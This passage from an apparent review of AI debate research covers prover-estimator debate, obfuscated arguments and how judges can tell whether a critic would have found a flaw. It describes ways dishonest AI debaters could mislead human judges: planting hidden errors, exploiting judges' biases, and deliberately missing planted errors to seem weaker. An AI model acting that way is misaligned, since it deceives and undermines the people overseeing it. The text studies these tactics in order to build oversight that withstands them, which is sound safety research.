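(the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that can be as small as one likes if the estimator is large enough. A prover that is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most 80% of the full honest reward, plus η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are fragile and nobody can answer its subclaims.

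Together, the two results imply that the prover has an incentive to be honest. Suppose that each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that η is at most ε/ρ^(d+1). Then, when both debaters play close to their best, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For ε = 1%, that is more than 95%.

To show that a good estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one that gives every combination of answers the same probability, and improve it in small steps. At each step they ask whether the prover has any test that distinguishes the estimates from the truth, on average over all questions. Suppose subclaims that cite official statistics are true 90% of the time, but the estimator gives them a probability of 70%. A prover that noticed this could gain steadily by calling those estimates too low. The next step shifts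 the estimates to reduce the gain from this test, and then they look for another test.

This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting a set of numbers step by step as new errors are found. The method limits how much total error can build up over many steps, even if an adversary picks the errors. If the prover always had another test that worked well, the total would exceed that limit, so after enough steps no test gains the prover more than a small amount. The prover can't build a test from a flaw it can't locate, so the estimator doesn't have to locate that flaw either.

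The procedure only shows that such an estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run", because each step needs the right answers to the subclaims, and finding those could take an exponential amount of computing. But they can bound the size of the finished estimator, which consists of a limited number of corrections. Developers would have to find a similar estimator by ordinary training, which Guan and Hou have attempted with language models in *When Debate Fails*.

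The bound on the estimator's size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) appears because q subclaims have 2^q combinations of answers. The number of correction steps in the bound grows with the square of that, and the estimator also has to write out a probability for every combination. Each extra subclaim makes the bound a little more than eight times as large.

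In the example with two levels of eight, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires η to be about 1/51,000. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is then above 10^18 operations for each bit of the question, even though the judge could simply read the argument's 64 leaves. The claim about 99 published papers, which was a good example of a low-sensitivity argument, would need a factor of 2^297, or about 10^89. The theorem is therefore useful only if the prover uses a few subclaims at a time and many levels. A trained estimator might need far fewer operations than the bound, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

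### The correction of July 2026

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem, which the revision's last three authors found and fixed. That version defined an argument as stable if changing all its conditional probabilities by less than some small amount changed the probability of the conclusion by at most half that amount. The revision instead defines stability using each subclaim's separate, or marginal, probability.

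The difference matters because an estimator can make its errors happen together. Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of 99 subclaims and all 99 are true. The estimator assigns a 99% chance to all of them being true and a 1% chance to all of them being false. Each marginal probability is off by one percentage point, and so is the probability of the conclusion, so the error hasn't halved. The old definition doesn't cover this estimator, because if the first subclaim is assumed false, the estimator gives the second a 0% chance of being true, which is off by 100 points. But the prover can seldom exploit that error, because the first subclaim comes out false in only one draw out of 100.

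Under the new definition, errors can grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level. Stability is therefore equivalent to a limit on sensitivity, and the theorem's reward for honesty depends directly on how fragile the argument is.

The revision leaves out the first version's theorem that enough independent evidence can make an argument stable. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, shows that even a small hidden correlation can undermine this approach. If errors have a pairwise correlation of 1%, any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent votes.

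### Right on average, or on every question

The estimator's guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Its estimates may be badly wrong on some of them, as long as the prover can't tell which. The guarantee is therefore not much help to people who need the answer to one particular question.

The guarantee also depends on who moves first. The prover and the estimator reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader, here the prover, commits to a strategy and a follower, the estimator, chooses the best response to it. Every prover has a good estimator, but different provers may need different ones, so the estimator has to catch up when training changes the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against a well-prepared opponent.

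The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 has neither limitation. Its critic picks subclaims at random with calculated probabilities, and this one strategy works against every prover and on every individual question. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does, so Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable. The critic also doesn't need estimates of 2^q combinations.

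That leaves less reason to use prover-estimator debate for arguments with a clear structure. Its one remaining practical advantage is that nobody has to calculate the argument's sensitivity. If an argument is in ordinary language and no formula connects the subclaims to the conclusion, an estimator could still say how likely it finds each part, whereas Li and colleagues' critic needs the formula.

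### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but she commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Prover-estimator debate still doesn't distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and need most of their steps. It removes the reward for making obfuscated arguments, but leaves very little reward for making those honest ones as well.

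Barnes was commenting on the first version, in which an argument that needs all its steps didn't count as stable. The revised definition admits such arguments with a high sensitivity, but this helps only if they are small. An honest prover who reaches 64 leaves through six rounds of splitting each claim in two has a guaranteed payoff of 1/128. With 20 rounds and about a million leaves, the payoff is about 1/2,000,000. Honesty is still the better strategy in theory, but its advantage is too small to detect with any realistic amount of training.

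Pfau asked Barnes why she didn't see the result as a bigger step. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments need only be a problem for completeness, in which case most other people who had worried about them should still change their minds substantially. Or she might think that the small estimators in the proof were too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. Irving agreed with her original comment and added that experiments since *Debate update* had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers had not studied them in enough detail.

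In the original game, a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, so nobody could trust a win. Under the new rules, if their assumptions hold, people can put some trust in a well-trained prover's answers but will get fewer of them. The new rules are safer, but they are less useful if, as Barnes and Christiano believe, many important decisions have no small or robust argument to support them.

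How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. Barnes thinks it plausible that her recipe for building an obfuscated argument for any claim doesn't work, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Pfau is more concerned with the resources debate requires. Based on his experience with current models, he expects them to keep applying what they learn on checkable problems to vaguer ones. Debate would then be worth using if it made this more reliable without requiring too many resources.

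### When the prover knows where the flaw is

The estimator's approach of spreading doubt evenly works because the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either. A reader called Gurkenglas asked what happens if only the prover knows.

In the example with two levels of eight, the prover can plant a false leaf and remember where it is. It picks the subclaim above that leaf, calls 87.5% too high, and loses nothing on average in round two. It then picks the false leaf and calls 98.4% too high. The judge agrees, and the prover gains 63/64, which is 504 times the guaranteed reward for an honest argument. Training would therefore teach the prover to plant errors and then expose them itself.

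Irving replied that the two debaters are supposed to have the same knowledge and skills, as two copies of one model would. The proof builds this in by letting the estimator run the prover's strategy. The estimator can then test draft estimates on that strategy and lower any that the prover would call too high. With real models, Irving suggests letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or its context, the text the prover is working from. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that it can navigate but the estimator can't defend against. Any result of this kind therefore needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows", where B is the estimator and A the prover.

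This condition is hard to meet. Two copies of a model start with the same knowledge, but training them for different jobs makes them diverge. A prover that gets hundreds of times more reward by keeping a secret also has a strong incentive to keep it out of any text the estimator can read.

### Judges who are wrong in a predictable way

The protocol also treats the judge's answer at a leaf as true. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked about a judge who always finds unpleasant statements improbable and pleasant ones probable. The prover can exploit this bias because it writes the subclaims and chooses among them.

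Suppose the estimator correctly gives a high probability to the claim that nine in ten patients survive the first year after an operation. The prover restates this as the subclaim that one in ten patients dies within the year. Steiner concluded that the estimator loses whether it gives the subclaim a high or a low probability. If the probability is high, the prover calls it too high, and the biased judge agrees. If the estimator predicts the judge's bias and gives a low probability, it contradicts its first estimate, and the prover gets the consistency reward.

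Irving accepted that this is a big issue. Debate is a shortcut for a large calculation that people could in principle do by asking the judge about every leaf. If the judge is biased enough, the full calculation gives the wrong answer, so no shortcut to it can be safe.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a partial remedy. The debater attacking the claim may overwrite the judge's answers to up to a small fraction ε of all questions, but it has to fix a rule beforehand for which ones. In practice, a saved copy of the debater would answer "overwrite or not" for each question, and the judge would test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overwrite too many. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the other side can then win exactly when it has an argument that survives any errors in a fraction ε of the judge's answers. Irving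 doesn't know whether this still works for debaters with limited computing power, which are the ones that obfuscated arguments can fool.

It is also unclear which questions the fraction should refer to. A judge may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Measuring the error rate on the questions debaters raise would avoid this, but many of those questions have no known right answer to compare with the judge's. One suggestion in the comments is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample. Another is to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little.

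Overwriting also hinders honest provers. A reader pointed out that the attacking debater could use its whole allowance on the questions that bear on the disputed claim, which may be a tiny fraction of all questions. An argument that needs all 64 of its leaves fails as soon as the attacker overwrites one.

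## Testing whether a flaw would have been found

Prover-estimator debate rejects true arguments that are too fragile, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. But a critic who says that there is a flaw somewhere has usually looked for it and failed to find it. The judge can also use this failed search as evidence, by asking whether the critic would have found a flaw if there had been one.

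### What a failed search shows

Suppose a search finds a flaw with probability s if the argument has one. If the argument is sound, the search always comes up empty. If it is flawed, the search comes up empty with probability 1 − s. By Bayes' rule, an empty search therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by

1 / (1 − s)

If s is 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.05. An undecided judge moves from 50% to 51%, and a judge who had accepted the honest debater's 5% in the 64-leaf example stays at about 5%. If s is 0.9, the factor is 10, so the undecided judge moves to 91% and the other to 34%. Checking k of the 64 leaves at random gives s = k/64.

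This is why a failed search supports the primality proof for RSA-2048 but not the claim that the number has no factors. An error in the proof would be in a short theorem that mathematicians have long understood, or in a calculation a computer can repeat, so s is close to 1. To find the error in the other argument, someone has to find a factor. There are about 10^305 primes with 1,024 binary digits, so even a computer that tried a billion billion of them would have almost no chance. Here s is practically zero, so the judge learns almost nothing when neither debater finds a mistake.

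A low s is possible even when an argument contains many errors. Barnes and colleagues describe a dispute about a count over a long range, where the debaters have only rough estimates for long intervals. The dishonest debater claims a total that is, say, 1,000 too high. At each split it divides the excess evenly between the two halves, so neither half looks clearly wrong. The honest debater has to pick a half at random, and about half of the remaining errors are in the other one. After ten splits about one error is left, and after twenty the chance that the chosen interval contains an error is about 1 in 1,000.

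Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt can find what the first one missed. Suppose a model always notices the same half of all flaws and misses the rest. Then s stays at 0.5 however often it looks, and finding nothing never more than doubles the odds that the argument is sound. If ten independent searches with the same s all found nothing, they would multiply those odds by about 1,000. Two debaters that are copies of one model probably miss the same flaws, so the second one's failure to find a flaw may add little evidence.

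### Estimating s with planted errors

The most direct way to estimate s is to plant errors in sound arguments and count how many a debater finds. Researchers have done this with AI systems that review papers and calculations, and the results depend heavily on the type of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. One model found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, and the other found less than 30%. Neither found any of the errors that reversed a trend. Asking the models to verify what they read raised the overall detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%, so s also depends on how thoroughly the debater searches.

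*EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual errors in engineering solutions, each misstating a rule or formula without changing any digits. Four AI judges recognised at most about a third of them. A dishonest debater can choose the type of error that reviewers miss most often, so an average over all types will overestimate s.

*FaithSieve* (2026) scores proof checkers separately on whether they can tell valid proofs from invalid ones and whether they name the first wrong step. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The judge should take s from the second measure, because the debater failed to name the wrong step.

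False alarms weaken the inference further. If a check also flags sound arguments with probability f, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by (1 − f)/(1 − s). One check in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, caught 37% of planted errors and flagged 5% of correct results. When such a check finds nothing, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, which takes a judge from 50% to 60% confidence that the argument is sound. False alarms do less harm in a debate if the judge can check the step that the critic names.

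The critic benefits if s looks low, so it can miss planted errors on purpose. If it could find 90% of them but ignores half of those, s looks like 0.45, and a judge who started undecided ends up 65% confident that the argument is sound instead of 91%. The prover benefits if s looks high, but it can't fake finding an error if only the judge knows where the errors are, so it makes sense to test a copy of the prover instead. If both debaters are copies of one model, the score should carry over to the critic, which had a strong incentive to search the real argument properly because finding a flaw would have won the debate.

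The prover can still push for easy errors to be planted, and a convincing score takes many trials. Finding 20 planted errors out of 20 shows with 95% confidence that s is at least 0.86, which multiplies the odds by about 7. Moving a judge from 5% to 95% requires multiplying the odds by 361. Showing with the same confidence that s is high enough for that takes about 1,080 successes in a row.

### Challenging the prover on related problems

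In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a test that the critic can run during the debate. A prover that says RSA-2048 has no factor in a certain range implies that it can settle such questions. The critic multiplies two large primes and asks a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in some range. The critic knows the answer because it chose the primes, so it can prove the copy wrong if it answers incorrectly.

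The formal model has two oracles, black boxes that answer a question in one step. H gives the human judge's answers and D gives the debaters' answers. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know", and D can answer everything H can. A longer calculation using only H can reproduce any answer from D.

Suppose the prover's calculation has t steps, each relying on an answer from D that takes t human-checkable steps to justify. Writing out everything for the judge takes t² steps, but a debate that expands only one disputed step takes 2t. If t is 1,000, the debate takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. The saving disappears if the prover writes "yes" or "no" where D would say "I don't know". One of those answers may be wrong without either debater knowing which, so the critic has to expand all of those answers.

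Brown-Cohen and Irving's modified protocol gives the critic two options:

1. It can point to a step it thinks is wrong, as before.
2. It can make up a question along with a witness, which is extra information (such as the two primes) that lets it answer a question D can't. A fresh copy of the prover gets the question without the witness. If the copy doesn't answer it, the critic may continue the debate on that question. If the copy does, the critic has to point to a step in the original argument.

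This works only if the critic can make such questions, called trapdoor instances, and the prover cannot tell them from the questions that really arise in the debate.

The critic can't always make questions with known answers. Suppose h is a cryptographic hash function, so nobody can work backwards from its output to its input, and the problem is to find, for a given x, some w that makes h(x, w) equal a fixed target. To make a question with a known answer, the critic would have to find such a w itself, which is the original hard problem. If the target can vary, the critic can pick x and w at random, calculate y = h(x, w), and ask for a w that gives y. Nobody who lacks w can tell this y from a random one.

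They also considered a more general recipe. Suppose "Is there a solution that passes this test?" and "Is there one that fails it?" come up about equally often. The critic could then pick any candidate solution and ask whichever question it answers. But this would require debaters to answer questions that are beyond them. Computers can easily tell whether a network has a path of at most k steps between two points, but telling whether it has a path of more than k steps that visits no point twice is NP-hard.

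A reader pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know", since it would notice that it doesn't know the factors of the critic's number. The reply was that this answer would count against the prover only if the new problems were about as hard as the original ones, and that nobody knew how to usefully formalise that similarity.

A dishonest prover can exploit this gap by doing well on easy problems that look related. It might claim that random numbers the same length as RSA-2048 are a fair comparison. About 92% of those numbers have a prime factor below 1,000, so the prover could find a factor of most of them within a fraction of a second. A judge who concluded that s was 0.92 would multiply the odds by about 12, although the prover can't factor any product of two large primes. A dishonest critic attacking a true argument would instead pick problems harder than any the argument relies on.

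Another idea in the same discussion is to give one debater more computing power and see whether the answer changes. When the question is which of many designs is best, extra work usually turns up something better, so a critic who still finds nothing better with ten times the resources has given the judge real evidence. In factoring, however, a search can make no visible progress until it finds a factor, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence.

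### Cross-examining a copy of the opponent

If the prover knows where the flaw is, the critic may be able to find it by cross-examining an earlier copy of the prover, as debaters could in the OpenAI trials. The copy doesn't know which branch of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer to protect that branch.

This works best on flaws hidden by ambiguous wording. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater said that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The honest debater can ask a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If it means only the ice, the total displacement may not have increased, so the water may not spill. If it includes the air, the claim that the iceberg sinks lower is wrong, because the air escapes. Either way, the honest debater knows which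 step to attack, so s should be high for flaws of this type.

Cross-examination doesn't help when the prover can't locate the flaw either. Barnes found this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that, ignoring friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so its water squirted further. She knew everything her opponent knew and still couldn't point to the mistake. A dishonest prover can therefore pass cross-examination by committing to every detail of an argument whose flaw it doesn't know.

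The rules can also put honest debaters at a disadvantage. The questioner may ask roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If an honest copy gives a careless answer one time in 20, ten attempts will include at least one careless answer about 40% of the time.

Barnes and colleagues also worry that training might never settle. A debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but are unpredictable to its opponent, another copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but can't secretly agree on one. They think such a game has no equilibrium. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether prover-estimator debate could restore counterarguments and cross-examination without again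 allowing obfuscated arguments.

### Debating what kind of argument it is

The honest debater could also start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is of a kind that hides errors. A reader proposed this in response to *Debate update*, and Barnes agreed that it was the obvious next step.

In the pipe debate, she had a reason a judge could follow. The dishonest answer could be right only if friction or some other energy loss made the difference, but Bernoulli's principle assumes that no energy is lost. An argument from that principle alone therefore couldn't justify the answer, whichever step was wrong.

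Most such reasons are harder to explain. Barnes and Christiano consider an honest debater defending a long, true argument who wants to convince the judge that its opponent would have found any flaw. They say this can fail because the opponent might not have found it, because the honest debater might not know whether the opponent would have, or because it might know only from having seen many examples, which it can't convey in a debate. An honest critic has the same difficulty showing that a flaw would have escaped notice.

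Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the judge can count how many the debater finds without understanding how it finds them. But someone has to write errors as subtle as the one that may be in the argument. A judge who doesn't know physics can't do that for a physics debate, and a copy of the debaters may write only errors that it would notice itself.

A dishonest critic can accuse any long, true argument of being the kind that hides errors, and a dishonest prover can answer such an accusation with a second obfuscated argument. The separate debate is therefore useful only if it can be settled by a short argument, like the point about energy loss.

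### Arguments that match the debaters' understanding

In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes divides arguments into two classes. An argument is "not obfuscatable" if it mirrors the debaters' understanding, so that they could easily tell which branch contained a flaw if there were one. It is "obfuscatable" if they couldn't. She says this is the difference, apart from size, between the primality proof and the factoring argument. The debaters can use mathematical concepts to check quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have nothing comparable for working out where a factor lies.

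Suppose a prover splits every claim in two for 20 levels, which gives about a million leaves, and a single false leaf would ruin the argument. If there is one, a critic looking for it picks the branch that leads to it with probability r at each level, so the critic reaches the false leaf with probability s = r^20.

| Chance of picking the right branch (r) | Chance of finding the flaw (s) | Factor by which an empty search multiplies the odds |
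|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1.000001 |
| 95% | 36% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 82% | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 50 |

The argument is equally long and fragile in every row. If the critic can only guess, the judge learns nothing from its failure to find a flaw. If the critic is right 99.9% of the time at each level, one search that finds no flaw and ends in a single checked leaf raises an undecided judge's confidence in the argument to 98%. A protocol that could tell these cases apart could accept some of the long, fragile, true arguments that limits on sensitivity exclude. Barnes adds that such a protocol still wouldn't cover knowledge that no human-understandable argument can support.

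Li and colleagues proved a lower bound that would require more than 900,000 checks for an argument of this shape. The bound assumes that knowing one of the judge's answers doesn't help predict the others, but a debater with the right concepts can often tell which of two lemmas is false before anyone checks a leaf. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could beat their bound by using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the prover.

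Any such protocol would have to measure r at every level, because a dishonest prover can build nearly the whole tree from material that both debaters understand and hide the flaw behind one obfuscated split. If r is 99.9% at all 20 levels, s is 98%. If r drops to 50% at one level, s falls to 49%, and a search that finds nothing only doubles the odds that the argument has no flaw. If the obfuscated split has 1,000 parts instead of two, s falls to about 1 in 1,000.

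## Declining to engage with the argument

If a critic had almost no chance of finding a flaw in an argument, further searching won't help the critic or the judge. An honest debater in that position may do better to stop arguing about its opponent's steps. It can do so in four ways:

- It rests its case, defending its own argument and leaving the opponent's unanswered.
- It declines to pick a branch, so it doesn't choose which subclaim the debate should turn to next.
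- It asks for the full text and won't respond until the opponent has written out every step.
- It says that it can't tell, either which step fails or whether the conclusion is true.

In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater could rely on the primality test. It could also decline to choose between the two ranges in which its opponent says there is no factor. Asking for the full text would be pointless because nobody could write out a check of every possible factor. The debater could truthfully say it can't tell where the factors are, but it would be lying if it said it couldn't tell whether there are any.

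### Arguments that take longer to answer than to make

The first reason to refuse is that answering takes time. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this in a simple mathematical model. The world is an infinite list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They take turns revealing one at a time, and they don't lie because the judge could check and penalise a lie. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters choose which ones to reveal. The judge has limited patience, so each side gets a fixed number of turns. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

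Kovařík and Carey then add a distraction to a question whose true answer is 1. They pick two more features, a problem and a fix. If the problem feature is exactly 1, the answer becomes 0, unless the fix feature is also exactly 1. A problem is so unlikely that the judge disregards it at first. But when the dishonest debater reveals that the problem feature is 1, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix.

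In a harsher version, each problem needs several fixes. Suppose each side has ten turns and each problem needs four fixes. The honest debater can deal with two problems in eight turns, but not a third, so the dishonest debater wins using three of its ten turns. If each problem needs eleven fixes, the dishonest debater wins with a single problem.

Ignoring the distractions doesn't help the honest debater in this model, because the judge assumes that a fix nobody has revealed doesn't exist. Refusing to engage works only if the judge understands that the honest debater would have run out of turns anyway. Kovařík and Carey mention an extension in which the judge may disregard suspicious or uninformative debates.

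A dishonest debater can also beat a long conjunctive argument without engaging with it. Suppose an honest debater correctly claims that 20 coins all landed heads. It reveals ten heads in its ten turns, while its opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge still gives the claim a 1 in 1,024 chance of being true, because ten coins remain unseen.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If it changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This check would catch a debater that saved a distraction for the last turn, but not the three distractions or the silent opponent, which win in either order.

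### Knowing that an argument is misleading

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl gives a general defense of refusing to engage with arguments in his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He argues that people can know a conclusion is false even after studying an argument for it, finding each step compelling and failing to see what is wrong. He also argues that people should act on what they know, and that if they know an argument is misleading, they should not become more confident in its conclusion. Fantl applies this to controversial questions, such as who shot President Kennedy, as well as to trick arguments like Zeno's proof that nothing moves.

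*The Limitations of the Open Mind* concludes that people shouldn't be open-minded about arguments they know to be misleading. According to a review, the book defines an open-minded person as someone willing to be significantly persuaded by an argument if they spend a long time on it, find its steps compelling and can't locate a flaw. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in that situation.

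Fantl adds that people sometimes shouldn't discuss such an argument, because discussing it with a closed mind can be manipulative or ineffective. This concern matters less in AI debate, because a debater has to persuade the judge rather than its opponent, and the judge knows the debater is defending a side.

Fantl also thinks a lack of expertise can help someone know that an argument is misleading. Amateurs expect a bad argument in an unfamiliar field to look good to them, so they learn little from failing to find a flaw in it. In the terms of the previous section, their chance s of finding a flaw is low.

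Ballantyne's *Let Me Think About It More* questions whether being an amateur helps justify a refusal. An amateur's feeling that the conclusion is obviously false may be as unreliable as their search for flaws. A debater is therefore justified in refusing only if it is good at judging the conclusion but bad at finding errors in this particular argument. The physicist with the perpetual motion blueprint, an expert on energy who has never seen this machine, meets both conditions.

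Scott Alexander describes an everyday version of refusal in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay that he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, then of the replies to them, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks, some of them almost as convincing as Velikovsky, who contradicted one another about, for example, whether Noah's flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis or of a change in the earth's orbit.

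Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to trust the professors. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior. In other words, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is when a debater presents a 64-leaf argument that it could have built for either side. Alexander refuses to engage with arguments mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

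An honest debater could use the same splitting rule to build a 64-leaf argument for the opposite conclusion, and so show the judge what Alexander learned from the cranks. A judge who can check only a few leaves will probably find no fault in either argument, though at least one of them must be wrong. A dishonest debater can do the same to a true argument, but if only spot checks support that argument, the judge should discount it too. The demonstration fails against a computer-checked proof, because nobody can produce one for the opposite conclusion.

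### The charge of dogmatism

Refusing to consider arguments against what one knows leads to a well-known paradox. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, according to Borges, and Gilbert Harman discussed a version in 1973, long before Kripke published his own in 2011. Suppose a debater knows from a primality test that a number is composite. The paradox then runs as follows:

1. The number is composite, so any evidence that it is prime is misleading.
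2. The debater should ignore evidence that it knows is misleading.
3. So the debater should ignore any future evidence that the number is prime.

Harman replied that new evidence can change what someone knows. A debater that learns the program running the test had a bug may no longer know that the number is composite, and then it has no grounds for calling the new evidence misleading. Borges also argues that Kripke's argument for dogmatism fails. Veber treats the paradox as a question about how to conduct inquiry and answers it with a policy of "following the argument wherever it leads". Fantl accepts the dogmatic conclusion in some cases.

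Neither Veber's policy nor Fantl's suits a debater facing an obfuscated argument. A debater that follows the argument reaches a false conclusion through steps that nobody can fault. Ignoring the argument is safe only if the debater knows the conclusion is false, and a debater that is mistaken about this will feel just as sure as one that knows. A debater that claims 95% confidence avoids both problems because it never has to decide in advance to ignore later arguments.

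People who refuse too readily to engage with arguments also miss some that are right. Anyone who dismissed the proof against the exponential time hypothesis would have made this mistake. Alexander says that people who never develop learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he also thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

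He thinks responsible doctors handle this well. They ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, until further studies and meta-analyses confirm the results. Their refusal is temporary, because they can say what evidence would change their minds.

### Asking for the full text

A debater that asks for the full text also says what would make it engage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can win once it has that text. In the paper's simplest protocol of this kind, one debater writes out its whole argument as a transcript with one small step per line. The other debater names a line that it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that line.

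The honest debater can go through the same reasoning itself and compare its transcript with the opponent's. The first line where the opponent's transcript differs must be a mistake, because all the lines before it agree. For an argument of T steps, this takes the debater work proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The protocol is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited resources. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because a transcript that ends in a wrong answer always contains a wrong line.

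In the 64-leaf example, a debater that could check leaves as well as the judge would read all 64 and name the false one, so it would no longer have to spread its doubt evenly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can predict very accurately how a person would answer any question in the transcript, but acknowledge that this may be too generous.

Another version is for questions on which people disagree. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study because of a flaw in its methods. It must give the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If its opponent objects, human raters answer that one question, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

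This version needs many human answers when an argument is fragile. The number needed grows with the square of K, a counterpart of the sensitivity ρ for answers that are themselves probabilities. The protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which means well below 100 for an argument of 10,000 steps. If such an argument needs every step, its K can be 10,000. Even with a K of 1, the constants in the paper imply roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question, so the theorem is a guide to how the number of answers grows rather than to how many developers would need in practice.

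The protocol also requires an argument short enough to write down, which the original proposal did not. Irving and colleagues ranked problems by how many turns a debate needs. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, and a judge who checks one debater's solution can settle those in NP. Each further turn extends the class of problems a judge can settle, and when the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, that class is PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano's team extended this to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination.

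Working out whether a player can always win a board game is an example of a problem in PSPACE. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, with ten legal moves at every turn, and a debater claims that the first player can always win. A complete written proof has to cover every sequence of 20 moves that the second player might make, which is 10^20 games. In a debate, the debaters play only one game, and the judge sees who wins.

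But the debater defending a true claim must find a good move at each of its 20 turns. With unlimited computing power, it could search all the possible games. A debater with limited power may have excellent reasons to think the first player can win and still lose because it doesn't know the right moves. Debate can solve every problem in PSPACE only if the debaters already know how to find good moves in a game tree too large for anyone to write out.

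The smaller class MA contains problems whose proofs are short enough to write out. A problem is in MA if every true claim has a proof that a checker using random numbers accepts with probability above 2/3, and the checker accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with probability below 1/3. The proof's length and the checker's work may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A long legal contract with a justification for every clause could meet this condition, but the proof of 10^20 games could not. When Barnes and Christiano say that debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions in MA, they mean that debate can't be used to verify an argument much larger than the debaters could work through themselves.

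A reader of *Debate update* proposed a similar written format. Each debater would write a detailed argument, and its opponent could quote any passage and call it unsupported. The author would then have to quote the sentences that support the passage. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagines running debate in practice, but that it takes time proportional to the length of the argument and doesn't go beyond MA.

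Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that powerful AI systems may do calculations that have no transcript short enough for people to check. They ask whether an intermediate kind of debate could handle such calculations, and in slides on the same work they leave obfuscated arguments for the future. If a text is too long to send, the debater could ask for a commitment to it instead. In one protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover sends checksums, short codes calculated from all its answers, before the judge chooses which answers to inspect. The checksums make it hard for the prover to change its answers later, but they don't let an honest opponent read those answers.

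A dishonest debater can abuse the right to ask for an argument's full text. It can demand the text of a true argument that is too long to write, or keep asking for more detail about steps the judge already understands. To prevent the second tactic, the judge has to decide beforehand what counts as a single step. Once the opponent has supplied the text, the debater that asked for it should have to identify a line it disputes or withdraw its objection.

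### Unanswered arguments in human and AI debates

In competitive debates between people, resting one's case is usually a way to lose. The *General Debate Judge Guide* tells judges to treat an argument they disagree with as valid if the other team ignored it or answered it poorly. Some judges are less strict. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of judges' statements, one warns debaters that the judge doesn't have to vote for an argument just because the other side dropped it.

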